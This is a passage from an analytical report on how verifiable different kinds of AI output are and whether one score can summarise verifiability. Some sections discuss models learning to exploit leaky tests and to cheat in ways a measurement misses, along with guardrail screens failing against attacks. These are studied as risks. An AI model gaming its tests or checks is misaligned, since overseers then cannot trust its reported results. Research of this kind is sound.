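| **Coverage** | Middle: the theorem may not be the intended one | Middle: maintainers want more than passing tests | Middle: rubrics leave things out | Middle: one school stands in for many | Low: one outcome barely tests a probability | Low: many effects go unmeasured |
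| **Cost** | High: computer time | High: computer time | Low: the doctor costs far more than the answer | Low: about as much as the first experiment | High: a quick search | Low: a large study |
| **Delay** | High: usually minutes or hours | High: minutes | High: the same day | Middle: months | Low: ten years | Low: three years |
| **Public** | High: anyone with the file and a computer | High: anyone with the code | Low: takes a doctor and the patient's records | Middle: any competent team with a school and the data | High: public record | Low: residents must trust the analysts |
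| **Local** | High: correct steps guarantee the whole | Middle: tests are separate but miss some faults between parts | Middle: criteria are separate but omissions slip through | Middle: the analysis splits up, the effect doesn't | Low: a single number has no parts | Middle: the claims split up, the overall balance doesn't |
| **Agreement** | High: separate kernels agree | Middle: separate test suites pass different programs | Middle: doctors often split | Middle: small studies often conflict | High: people agree on what happened | Low: analysts want different things |

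The forecast gets a high grade for soundness because looking up the outcome shows almost certainly what happened. Its grade for coverage is low because the user wants to know whether 30% was a good estimate, and a single outcome shows little about that. If the true chance was 30%, a rival who said 60% will still get the better score whenever the event happens, which is 30% of the time.

The evidence behind the grades is uneven. Researchers have measured errors for proofs, patches and clinical answers. The grades for the research claim rest partly on typical figures for small studies, and those for policy advice rest mostly on argument.

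### Why the grades are coarse

Scoring a patch's soundness at 7.2 out of 10 would suggest precision that nobody has. Public tests caught 82% to 91% of the wrong programs written by two small models, depending on the model and the problems, and those figures don't reliably predict how many of another agent's wrong programs the tests would catch.

Even with a careful scoring scheme, scorers can agree on the order of items but not on their scores. Three language models scored work tasks for Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, and they ranked occupations in nearly the same order. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average scores for each occupation correlated at about 0.97 with those of each of the other two models. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the average occupation got 29.0 from Gemini and 33.1 from GLM-5.3.

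Coarse grades can also hide differences between domains. Formal proofs and patches both get a middle grade for coverage. Yet about 87% of one set of machine-checked files stated the intended theorem, while maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed their tests.

### Which domains dominate which

One domain's profile dominates another's if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A flat that is cheaper than another, just as large and closer to work dominates it on those three dimensions. If it were further from work instead, neither would dominate, and the choice would depend on how much the tenant minds the journey. A ranking that leaves some pairs undecided is called a partial order. An undecided pair isn't a tie, because each domain is better than the other on at least one dimension.

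Six domains make 15 pairs, and one domain dominates the other in nine of them:

- The formal proof dominates all five other domains.
- The patch dominates the clinical answer and the policy advice.
- The clinical answer and the research claim each dominate the policy advice.

In the other six pairs, each domain has at least one advantage.

| Pair | The first is ahead on | The second is ahead on |
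|---|---|---|
| Patch and research claim | Completeness, cost, delay, public | Resistance |
| Patch and forecast | Coverage, delay, local | Soundness, resistance, agreement |
| Clinical answer and research claim | Completeness, delay | Resistance, public |
| Clinical answer and forecast | Coverage, delay, local | Soundness, completeness, resistance, cost, public, agreement |
| Research claim and forecast | Coverage, delay, local | Soundness, completeness, resistance, cost, public, agreement |
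| Forecast and policy advice | Soundness, completeness, resistance, cost, public, agreement | Local |

The clinical answer and the forecast differ the most. Anyone can check the forecast at almost no cost, and nobody will dispute the outcome, but it won't be known for ten years. A doctor can judge the clinical answer today, but the review is expensive and a second doctor may disagree. A patient deciding whether to take a painkiller tonight needs a check like the doctor's. Someone compiling a public record of which experts to trust would prefer checks like the forecast's, even if the record takes many forecasts and many years.

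The forecast is ahead of the policy advice on six dimensions but doesn't dominate it, because it is behind on local checks. Counting advantages doesn't settle which is more verifiable, since the dimensions may matter by very different amounts. The forecast's one disadvantage is easy to change, though. If the forecaster also supplied the reasoning and some shorter-range predictions that follow from it, a checker would have parts to examine. The forecast's grade for local checks would rise to middle, and it would then dominate the policy advice.

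Finer grades couldn't rank any of the six undecided pairs, because each domain would keep its advantages over the other. They could only undo some of the nine rankings. For example, running the kernel on a proof of 13 million lines takes more resources than looking up who won an election. A fine enough scale would put the forecast ahead on cost, and the proof would no longer dominate it, though hardly any user would care about that difference.

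### How far the dimensions go together

One domain dominates the other in nine of the 15 pairs. If all grades were equally likely and independent of each other, that would happen in only about one pair in 19, so the grades on different dimensions tend to rise and fall together. The six examples exaggerate this pattern, though, because they were chosen to run from proof to open judgment, and the two extremes account for most of the nine cases of dominance.

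Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's much larger set of tasks also shows this tendency. One of their eight dimensions roughly follows the familiar order, from code that compiles to the outcomes of psychotherapy. Others include whether software can simulate the setting and how often feedback arrives. A single factor accounts for 69.0% of the variation in the scores, and all eight dimensions rise with it. A second factor accounts for another 13.2% and mostly reflects whether an AI can do the task by sending commands to other software instead of clicking through screens made for people.

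The 69% may be too high because each model gave all eight scores in one response, after predicting the main obstacle, so an overall impression of the task could have influenced every score. The dimensions also concern how easily AI could learn a task, which overlaps with how easily someone could check the output but isn't the same.

### Changing only the producer

If the coding agent has trained on the same tests that check its patch, a pass may be much weaker evidence that the patch is correct, even though the project and the tests haven't changed.

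*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how the result can depend on the model's starting point. In an idealized version of training, the checker initially accepts two thirds of the outputs, and the researchers vary how many of those accepted outputs are wrong:

| Accepted outputs that are wrong at the start | All outputs that are correct at the start | What happens to correctness as acceptance rises |
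|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | It rises |
| 30% | 47% | It rises, then falls |
| 50% | 33% | It falls throughout |

Someone who saw only the acceptance rate would think the model was improving in all three cases.

With real tests, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found much less harm. It trained small models on 250 short Python exercises, using either the original tests, about three per exercise, or a different set of about 105 per exercise. After 400 training steps, the main model scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new exercises when trained with the weaker original tests. Those tests rewarded some faulty work and overstated the model's success during training by 8.4 points. Close to half of the wrongly rewarded programs had confirmed bugs. But their share didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. The models had at most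 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about whether a stronger agent would learn to exploit the tests.

The patch's soundness grade therefore stays at middle unless training teaches the agent to exploit the tests, in which case it falls to low. The patch would then no longer dominate the clinical answer, because the doctor would be a sounder checker than the tests. This assumes that nobody has trained the medical model to please doctors, since that training would lower the clinical answer's soundness grade too.

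The low grade for resistance doesn't depend on how that experiment came out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites Rajan's audit of two sets of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Worst-case soundness fails for those tasks, because a producer needs to find only one such solution.

### Changing only the checker

If a mathematician also read the formal statement, the proof's coverage would rise from middle to high. But the full check would then require expertise, so the proof's grade for public verifiability would fall from high to middle. The proof would no longer dominate the patch or the forecast, which anyone can check. Losing dominance doesn't always mean that an output has become harder to check, though. The kernel's result would still be public, and the improved check would be better for most purposes.

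The grades for policy advice would change more if the city asked a panel of experts to read the recommendation before deciding, instead of waiting three years. That might take three weeks and cost much less than the adviser's own work, which would raise the grades for delay and cost to middle. The clinical answer and the research claim would then no longer dominate the policy advice, since checking them is still expensive. But the panel would have even less evidence than the later study about what the charge will do, so the policy advice's grade for soundness would stay low.

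### Outputs and outcomes in government agencies

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government work by whether managers can observe the work itself (outputs) and whether they can observe its effects on society (outcomes). In *Social Sector Productivity*, Tavich (2017) applied the scheme to New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development.

| | Observable outcomes | Outcomes hard to observe |
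|---|---|---|
| **Observable outputs** | Production: paying income support to older people | Procedural: advising ministers on policy |
| **Outputs hard to observe** | Craft: helping people into work | Coping: care and protection by social workers |

Wilson's four types form a partial order. Production work dominates the other three types, and procedural and craft work each dominate coping work. Neither procedural nor craft work dominates the other, because managers can see only the work in procedural organizations and only the results in craft organizations.

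Policy advice is in the procedural group. A minister can read it, but usually can't tell what effect it had, which matches its low grades for soundness and coverage. None of the six running examples is craft or coping work, since they all start with an output that someone can inspect. A social worker, by contrast, may make the most important decisions in a family's living room, where no checker is present.

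Tavich found that real tasks often fit more than one of Wilson's categories. Paying income support is production work, but part of the job is preventing fraud, which depends more on officials' discretion and is harder to observe. Wilson advised using the scheme "with caution".

A task can also become easier to verify if managers measure something smaller. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, argued that no statistic for a whole city measures how well its police are doing, because the police only partly control the crime rate. Response times and arrests mostly measure activity. He suggested choosing one neighbourhood with a specific problem, such as a bar with frequent fights, and comparing conditions before and after the police act. A resident could count drug dealers on the street at fixed times, or researchers could survey people by telephone. Wilson expected that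 such measures might show a neighbourhood improving while the city's crime rate rose. These measures are easier to connect to what the police did, but they cover only a small part of a police force's work.

### Three ladders for AI safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Such a guarantee needs three components, and the paper grades each on its own ladder:

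- The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It runs from Level 0, where there is no model, to Level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world and needs no model.
- The specification defines which effects are acceptable. At Level 1, people judge by intuition. At Level 3, someone has written formal rules for a few limited properties, and at Level 7, the specification captures everything people might want.
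- The verifier shows whether the system meets the specification. Level 1 is improvised testing, and Level 9 is a proven limit on the probability of failure.

The verifier's ladder mostly measures soundness, and the specification's ladder mostly measures coverage. For example, when Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries replaced fuzzing, the verifier rose from about Level 4 or 5 to Level 9, but the specification stayed at about Level 3.

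A guarantee also depends on an accurate world model, which is easy to overlook with mathematical examples. To guarantee that a program is translated correctly from C to Rust, the world model needs to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, but to guarantee a medical diagnosis, it has to describe the human body and the outside causes of disease. If that description were wrong, the diagnosis could be wrong despite a flawless proof. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model has at most a small chance of being wrong at each step. If that chance is 0.1%, a perfect proof covering 100 steps gives only about 90% confidence that its conclusion holds in the real world.

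Dalrymple and colleagues let one system mix levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. But a single ladder can still combine different dimensions. Going from Level 9 to Level 10 on the verifier's ladder requires a proof short enough for people to read and check, which changes who can check it more than how sound it is. They note that Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since people need to understand only the small program that checks it.

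### Vague criteria and unreliable judges

Bowkis and colleagues separate the clarity of a task's criteria from how well people judge the results. They class writing, like recognizing a bus, as fuzzy but easy to supervise.

Bowkis and colleagues think language models probably write well because people can judge writing reliably, so developers can train models on it directly. They consider this simpler and more likely than the explanation some people give, that training on checkable tasks such as maths carries over to fuzzy ones. If they are right, good writing is little evidence that the same models will do well on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI system.

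"Writing" is probably too broad a category, since readers may easily judge whether an email is clear but struggle to judge whether an essay's argument is right. Bowkis and colleagues apply the distinction only to fuzzy tasks, but crisp tasks vary in the same way. For example, the forecast has a clear criterion, but nobody can apply it until ten years have passed.

A single number for verifiability hides differences like these. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts work by novelty and by verifiability, defined as how far a computer can check the output automatically, from 0 to 1. It predicts that an AI agent will correct its own mistakes when verifiability is high. A ten-year forecast should get close to 1 on that definition because a program can score it automatically, but an agent can't use the score to correct anything until the ten years are over.

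Catalini and colleagues do include delay, counting a task as verifiable by people if an expert can establish the truth within an acceptable time and for no more than the user will pay. For someone with a week and $20, the forecast and the clinical answer would both fail this test. More money would let the clinical answer pass but not the forecast, so it helps to know whether a task exceeds the limit on time or on money.

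### What survives of the order from proof to judgment

The usual ordering would put the six examples in the same order as the table's columns, from formal proof to policy advice. All nine pairwise rankings agree with it. The other six pairs don't support a ranking in either direction.

The formal proof stays at the top as long as the user wants a true theorem with the intended meaning. If the user wants a theorem worth having, the kernel's coverage falls to low, and the proof no longer dominates the patch, the clinical answer or the research claim. Policy advice stays at the bottom, meaning that it dominates none of the other domains, even when a panel reviews it in advance.

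The order of the four in the middle depends on what the user needs:

| What the user needs most | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| A quick verdict | Patch and clinical answer, research claim, forecast |
| A check that anyone can run | Patch and forecast, research claim, clinical answer |
| Resistance to a producer trying to get accepted | Forecast, research claim, patch and clinical answer |

The clinical answer ties for first on speed and ranks last on public checking, while the forecast ranks last on speed and first on resistance. For the producers and checkers in the table, the only consistent ranking among these four is that the patch is never harder to check than the clinical answer.

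## Whether one score can stand for all the dimensions

Six hand-picked examples can't show how much a single score would lose in general. The ten-year forecast, which is cheap to check but takes a decade, may just be an oddity. The case for one scale has three steps:

1. Across real tasks, a high grade on one dimension usually comes with high grades on the others.
2. One common factor explains most of the differences between tasks.
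3. A single number for that factor therefore loses little.

The best evidence for the first two steps comes from Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, whose scores for work tasks were also used above to test how much AI raters agree.

### Eight scores for 10,045 tasks

The 17,951 tasks come from O*NET, a US database of occupations. Physical tasks, such as laying stone, got zero. Another 10,045 tasks got scores from 1 to 10 on all eight dimensions, where 10 is best for training an AI by reinforcement learning. The figures below are from the main scorer, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

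| Dimension | What earns a 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification method | A program can settle whether the output is right | 5.2 |
| Simulability | A computer can copy the setting very cheaply | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every instance of the task has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 |
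| Feedback | Signals arrive at once and cover every step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can do the task through text or commands | 6.6 |
| Output tangibility | The task leaves a self-contained product to inspect | 6.6 |

A task's index is the average of its eight scores, rescaled so that all ones give 0 and all tens give 100.

To see how far the scores move together, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across tasks, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component would explain about 12.5% of the variation if the eight dimensions were unrelated, and the first would explain all of it if they always moved together. The first component explained 69.0%, the second 13.2% and the third 7.3%. Only the first two, which are the factors mentioned earlier, explained more than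 they would have in random data. The second consisted almost entirely of tool access.

The study also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.919. With k scores whose average correlation is r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For eight scores, an alpha of 0.919 means an average correlation of about 0.59. A high alpha is weak evidence that a set of scores measures one thing, though researchers often treat it as a sign of that. If four of the dimensions correlated with each other at 0.9, the other four did too, and the two groups were unrelated, alpha would still be 0.83.

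The published weights imply that a single score based on the first component would capture roughly 88% of the variation in verification scores, but no more than about 6% of the variation in tool access. Someone who knew only that score for a task could usually guess its verification score to within about 0.7 points. Their guess for tool access would typically be off by about 1.75 points, which is hardly better than guessing the average every time.

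A defender of the single scale could reasonably drop tool access, because it matters little to someone deciding whether to trust an output. The other seven dimensions correlate with each other at about 0.75 on average, and one factor would explain close to 80% of their variation. The first two steps of the argument look strong on these figures.

### One impression or eight judgments

Gemini gave all eight scores in a single response, so one general impression of a task could have influenced them all. Psychologists call this a halo effect.

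A halo alone could produce correlations this strong. Suppose the eight qualities were unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model added the same impression to all of them, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Every pair of scores would then correlate at 0.59, and the first component would explain 64% of the variation.

The study made a halo more likely by having the model describe the whole task before scoring it and by encouraging it to use the ends of the scale. But the model also had to write two or three sentences of justification before each score, which may have helped it consider the dimensions separately. Tool access is also evidence against a pure halo, because a general impression should have affected that score too. Some of the correlation is surely real. Payroll work, for example, follows fixed rules, which makes it easier to simulate and makes mistakes easier to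 detect.

Two other models gave similar scores, but they used the same rubric in the same format, so their agreement doesn't settle the question. A better test would be to score each dimension in a separate request, ideally with a different model for each, and measure how much of the correlation remained. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink don't report such a test.

The rubric's wording probably adds to the correlation too. A task gets the lowest grade for verification method if rare experts disagree about it and it leaves nothing to inspect. But output tangibility also measures whether a task leaves something to inspect, so a counselling session loses points twice for the same reason.

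### What the rubric merges and leaves out

The feedback score combines how soon results arrive with how far they can be broken down. A chess game between two computers may take minutes but end in a single result, while a year-long crop trial can give separate results for yield, disease and water use. Both might get a middling score, for opposite reasons. Someone who needs feedback within a week could use only the first kind.

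The rubric has no score for coverage, worst-case soundness or who can run the check. Leaving out the last makes sense in an index of how trainable tasks are, since a company can train a model against a private checker. But coverage and worst-case soundness matter a lot in training, because a model can learn to exploit whatever the check misses.

A component analysis can find patterns only among the dimensions it includes. The missing ones might rise with the common factor, or some might fall as it rises. Coverage could well fall in some cases, since people often make a check automatic by narrowing what it tests. A school that replaces teachers' reports with a multiple-choice exam gets faster and more consistent marks, but learns less about its pupils.

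### Correlations in narrower groups

The correlation between two measures depends on which tasks are in the sample. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with an older one that estimates how much language models could speed up each task. Across all 894 occupations, the correlation was 0.912. When they left out physical tasks, which tend to score low on both indices, it fell to 0.379. With a version of the older index based on human ratings, the correlation fell from 0.854 to −0.102.

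The component analysis already excludes physical tasks, so this comparison doesn't undermine the 69%. But correlations can also be weaker within narrower groups of digital tasks. Verification method and simulability correlate at 0.82 across the 10,045 tasks. If the scores followed a bell curve, the correlation would be only about 0.51 among the tenth of tasks with the best verification scores, because those tasks differ much less in verification.

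People often need grades for a narrow group like this. For example, a company choosing which of its twenty most verifiable tasks to automate first gets little help from knowing that data entry is easier to verify than an executive's decisions.

The extremes also include outputs from producers that have trained against the checker, which these scores don't describe. Soundness and cost might be correlated across ordinary office work but stop being correlated after such training, as happens when a model learns to exploit a cheap automatic test.

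### How the combining rule decides the ranking

Even if everyone agreed on the grades, someone would still have to choose how to combine them. Suppose task A gets 9 on one dimension and 2 on another, while task B gets 5 on both. Averaging the grades puts A ahead, 5.5 to 5, but scoring each task by its lowest grade puts B ahead, 5 to 2.

| Combining rule | Task A | Task B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
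| Equal weights | 5.5 | 5.0 | A |
| 40% on the first dimension, 60% on the second | 4.8 | 5.0 | B |
| Square root of the product | 4.2 | 5.0 | B |
| Lowest grade | 2 | 5 | B |

B has the higher weighted average when the weight on the first dimension is below three sevenths, or about 43%. If one task dominated the other, no set of positive weights could reverse their order. Weights therefore affect the ranking only when neither task dominates, and those are the pairs a single score was supposed to settle.

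The scale behind each grade can matter as much as the weights. Suppose a grade for delay runs from 10 for one minute to 1 for ten years. If the grade falls evenly with time, a check that takes a year gets 9.1. If it falls by the same amount each time the delay becomes ten times longer, the same check gets 2.3. Either scale is defensible, and switching between them could easily change which of two tasks has the higher average.

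Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use equal weights, partly to avoid arbitrary judgments about which dimensions matter most. They also argue that a perfectly verifiable task that nobody can simulate is no better suited to reinforcement learning than a perfectly simulable one that nobody can verify. This is a reason to treat the two dimensions alike, but it also suggests that strength on one can't make up for weakness on the other, whereas in an average it can.

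They call simulability a prerequisite and say training is impractical without it. Yet a task that nobody could simulate, with a 1 for simulability and a 10 for everything else, would get an index of 87.5. That is higher than the average of 76 for data entry keyers, the occupation with the highest index. If the lowest score determined the index, the same task would get 0.

The researchers do apply a rule like this to physical work. They give a task zero if it needs a body, on the grounds that good scores on other dimensions wouldn't make training feasible. The same reasoning seems to apply to a task that nobody can simulate.

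Using only the lowest score would be too strict. It would rank a task graded 9 and 2 no higher than one graded 2 and 2, and a single mistaken score could decide the result. A better compromise may be to set a minimum for each necessary dimension and average the rest.

Averaging across an occupation's tasks can also hide weaknesses. Psychotherapy outcomes are at the hard end of the verification scale, but marriage and family therapists score a few points above the median occupation, apparently because many other occupations include physical tasks that score zero. Someone who saw only the index might conclude that therapy is easier to verify than most work.

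### Training, trusting and settling a dispute

Sensible weights depend on what the check is for. Suppose an AI agent writes software for a payment system, and there are three ways to look for security flaws:

- A set of tests costs one cent to run and takes a minute.
- A private audit costs $50,000 and takes three weeks.
- In a public challenge, the company publishes the code and offers a reward for a year to anyone who can steal from a test account.

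These checks come in a different order for each of three purposes.

| Purpose | Best | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to write such software | Tests | Audit | Public challenge |
| Deciding next month whether to use the software | Audit | Tests | Public challenge |
| Settling a public dispute about its safety | Public challenge | Tests | Audit |

Training needs many verdicts. The arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues used 128,000 over 500 steps. Tests at one cent each would cost $1,280. Audits would cost $6.4 billion and, at three weeks per step, take about 29 years. The tests may still be a bad choice if the model learns to exploit them, but the other two checks are impossible at this scale.

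A bank that has to decide next month needs only one verdict, and the public challenge wouldn't finish in time. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious flaw that would cost the bank $10 million, and the audit would catch 90% of such flaws while the tests would catch 50%. The audit then reduces the expected loss by $800,000 more than the tests do, and costs $50,000 more.

In a public dispute, the company's critics have little reason to trust an auditor the company hired. They can run the tests themselves, but a theft from the test account is much clearer evidence for both sides. A year without a theft is weaker evidence in the company's favour, and its strength depends on how many skilled people tried.

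Whole domains change places in the same way, as the clinical answer and the ten-year forecast did in the comparison of the six examples.

The two kinds of checker error also lead to different rankings for different users. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies systems that run a low-resource check first and a more demanding one when the first isn't decisive enough. A Sudoku experiment set separate limits on the two kinds of error and measured accuracy and resource use. Changing one limit while holding the other fixed produced a family of trade-off curves, with no single best one. A user who mainly fears accepting a wrong answer and one who mainly fears rejecting a right one may therefore choose different settings of the same system. The first check was less useful on hard maths problems, where its scores for right and wrong answers overlapped a lot, so the second check was needed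 more often.

One number can be the right summary once the purpose is fixed. The bank can compare checks by adding the cost of each to the loss it expects from the flaws that check misses. But that number depends on the bank's own losses and deadline, so a company training a model can't reuse it.

### The dispute over Carlsmith's three classes

Some people accept that many factors affect verifiability but still think a single spectrum from easy to hard is the best way to discuss it. A reader argued this in response to Carlsmith, who divides research into number-go-up work, normal science and conceptual research.

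Carlsmith defines these classes by how people evaluate the work. Number-go-up work has a clear metric, but in normal science people also have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret its results. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of answering these questions, mainly because they can use experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. He thinks evaluation is harder where these tools are weaker. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

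In conceptual research, neither tool helps much, and people never get to see the answer. Carlsmith believes thinking and arguing can still provide some evidence, but he cites persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics as a reason for caution.

Research can involve deep conceptual thinking without belonging to this class. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. Work can also change class as it becomes easier to test. When researchers first proposed having AI systems debate each other, they could barely test the idea, but better models have since made useful experiments possible.

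The reader called the three classes an unnecessary distraction. In this view, the important question is how easy progress is to verify. People with good judgment can often work out the truth from indirect evidence, but others may not believe them. In science, these people can gather more direct evidence until nearly everyone has to accept the conclusion. In philosophy they often can't, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise to senior positions and hire others like themselves.

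Carlsmith replied that he was happy to say ease of verification is what ultimately matters. But he thought people also need to know what makes work easy or hard to verify, to judge whether alignment research is harder than other fields. He named experimental feedback and formal methods as two of the most important factors.

Carlsmith's answer seems right, though the reader's spectrum can still serve as a summary. The spectrum doesn't show what would make a project easier to verify, because two projects that are equally hard to verify can need different remedies. A neuroscientist may need better instruments, while a theorist may need to turn a vague claim into one that someone can prove or refute.

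Carlsmith's classes also rank differently on different dimensions. He notes that feedback on conceptual research doesn't have to wait for real-world experiments, which could make it faster than feedback in normal science. Number-go-up work is easy to measure but can have poor coverage. For example, a company could lower its models' measured cheating rate by training them, perhaps unintentionally, to cheat in ways the measurement misses.

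A second reader gave an example of a scientific result that is both easy and hard to check. The reader had found two figures for how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds, and suspected that the shorter one really measured how fast the chemicals drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures, so someone has to think of the mistaken assumption before anyone can test it.

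Carlsmith still counted this as normal science, because once someone suggests the explanation, an experiment could probably test it. The reader replied that this works only for ideas someone has proposed. As with software flaws, a researcher can usually confirm an omission that an AI system points out, but not its report that nothing is missing. The paper's stated claims may therefore be easy to verify even when it is hard to tell whether it omits something important, and a single grade would hide that difference.

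### Verifiability as a number between 0 and 1

*The Novelty Bottleneck* shows what a single number can do in a formal model. It estimates how much human effort each decision in a task requires when an AI agent does the work. If n is the share of decisions that are new to the agent, and v is the degree to which a computer can check the output, then:

effort per decision = n(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

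The first term is effort on new decisions, the second is human checking and the third is coordination. If 30% of the decisions are new, the effort per decision is 0.37 when v is 0, 0.225 when v is 0.5 and 0.08 when v is 1.

But the formula halves the checking effort whenever v is 0.5, even though that score could describe very different checks. One set of tests might catch half the mistakes in every program. Mistakes could then remain anywhere, so a person may still have to read everything. Another set might catch every mistake in half the programs and be unusable on the rest. A person can then skip the programs that the tests cover, so human checking falls by half.

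The paper presents its model as a deliberate simplification. Its main argument is that better checking reduces the effort per decision, but a task twice as long still takes about twice as much human effort. Any single measure of verifiability might be good enough for that argument, but someone choosing between the two sets of tests needs more information than one score provides.

Catalini and colleagues build their economic model around one dimension, measurability, and then divide work into four zones by the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying it. Work that is cheap to automate falls in the "Safe Industrial Zone" if it is affordable to verify and in the "Runaway Risk Zone" if it is not. The other two zones contain work that is hard to automate, separated by whether people can verify it.

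Distinguishing between the first two zones helps identify where companies may be tempted to use AI without checking its work. But the cost of verification combines money with delay, so a task's zone doesn't show whether hiring more experts would help, as with the clinical answer and the ten-year forecast above.

Even a model that focuses on one aspect of verifiability may need to add another. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* can count a task as fully verifiable even if finding the answer is intractable. But to conclude that training rewards will be free of noise from subjective disagreement, the paper requires both that people don't disagree about the answer and that a reasonably fast checker exists.

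### Ranking checkers by the source of their standard

Yin's Verification Autonomy Levels, proposed in August 2026, rank a checker by where its standard comes from and what a pass guarantees. Yin uses this one dimension, which is supposed to matter most for trust, instead of averaging many.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The AI model under test | Nothing |
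| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem | The output matches the rules |
| L2 | An independent source, such as a known answer | The answers given are right |
| L3 | A property that a program can fully decide | No answer is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, throughout the domain |
| L5 | A checker for any property at all | Everything, which is impossible |

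Substituting proposed solutions into an equation is an L2 check, while computing the full set of solutions and comparing the proposed ones with it is an L3 check. Yin thinks that open questions about the world, such as most medical diagnoses, can't be checked above L2, because no program can decide them completely.

These levels capture a real difference, since a model's check of its own work provides a weaker guarantee than an independent answer key. But Yin stresses that a level doesn't measure reliability. For example, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails uses one language model to screen another's inputs and outputs. Yin puts both screens at L0, yet in 30 runs of each of two attacks, the input screen blocked every attempt and the output screen blocked none.

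A checker can also move up a level without changing any verdicts. Yin had used a hand-written rule to flag diagnoses that went beyond the evidence. Replacing it with an established scoring system for appendicitis raised the checker to L3, but the checker flagged the same three cases. The new rule has a firmer basis, which may matter on other cases, but these three don't show that it is more accurate.

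The levels leave out cost, delay and who can run the check. L2 would include both comparing an exam answer with a key today and looking up an election result in ten years.

Assigning a level also takes some judgment. After Yin clarified the instructions, separate runs of a language model agreed with each other fairly well, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.84. But the kappa between a model and Yin was only 0.43 to 0.55 across several versions, and no independent human raters have tried the scheme yet.

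Yin also accepts that a system with several parts has no single level. Lean's kernel is an L4 checker for the claim that a theorem has a proof. But if an AI model wrote the formal statement and nobody has independently checked its meaning, the system is only at L0 for the claim that the theorem answers the user's question.

The right level depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone can state the desired property formally, so Yin does not recommend always choosing the highest level available. Letting a model check itself may be enough for a rough summary of a low-stakes document, but not for a hospital discharge summary.
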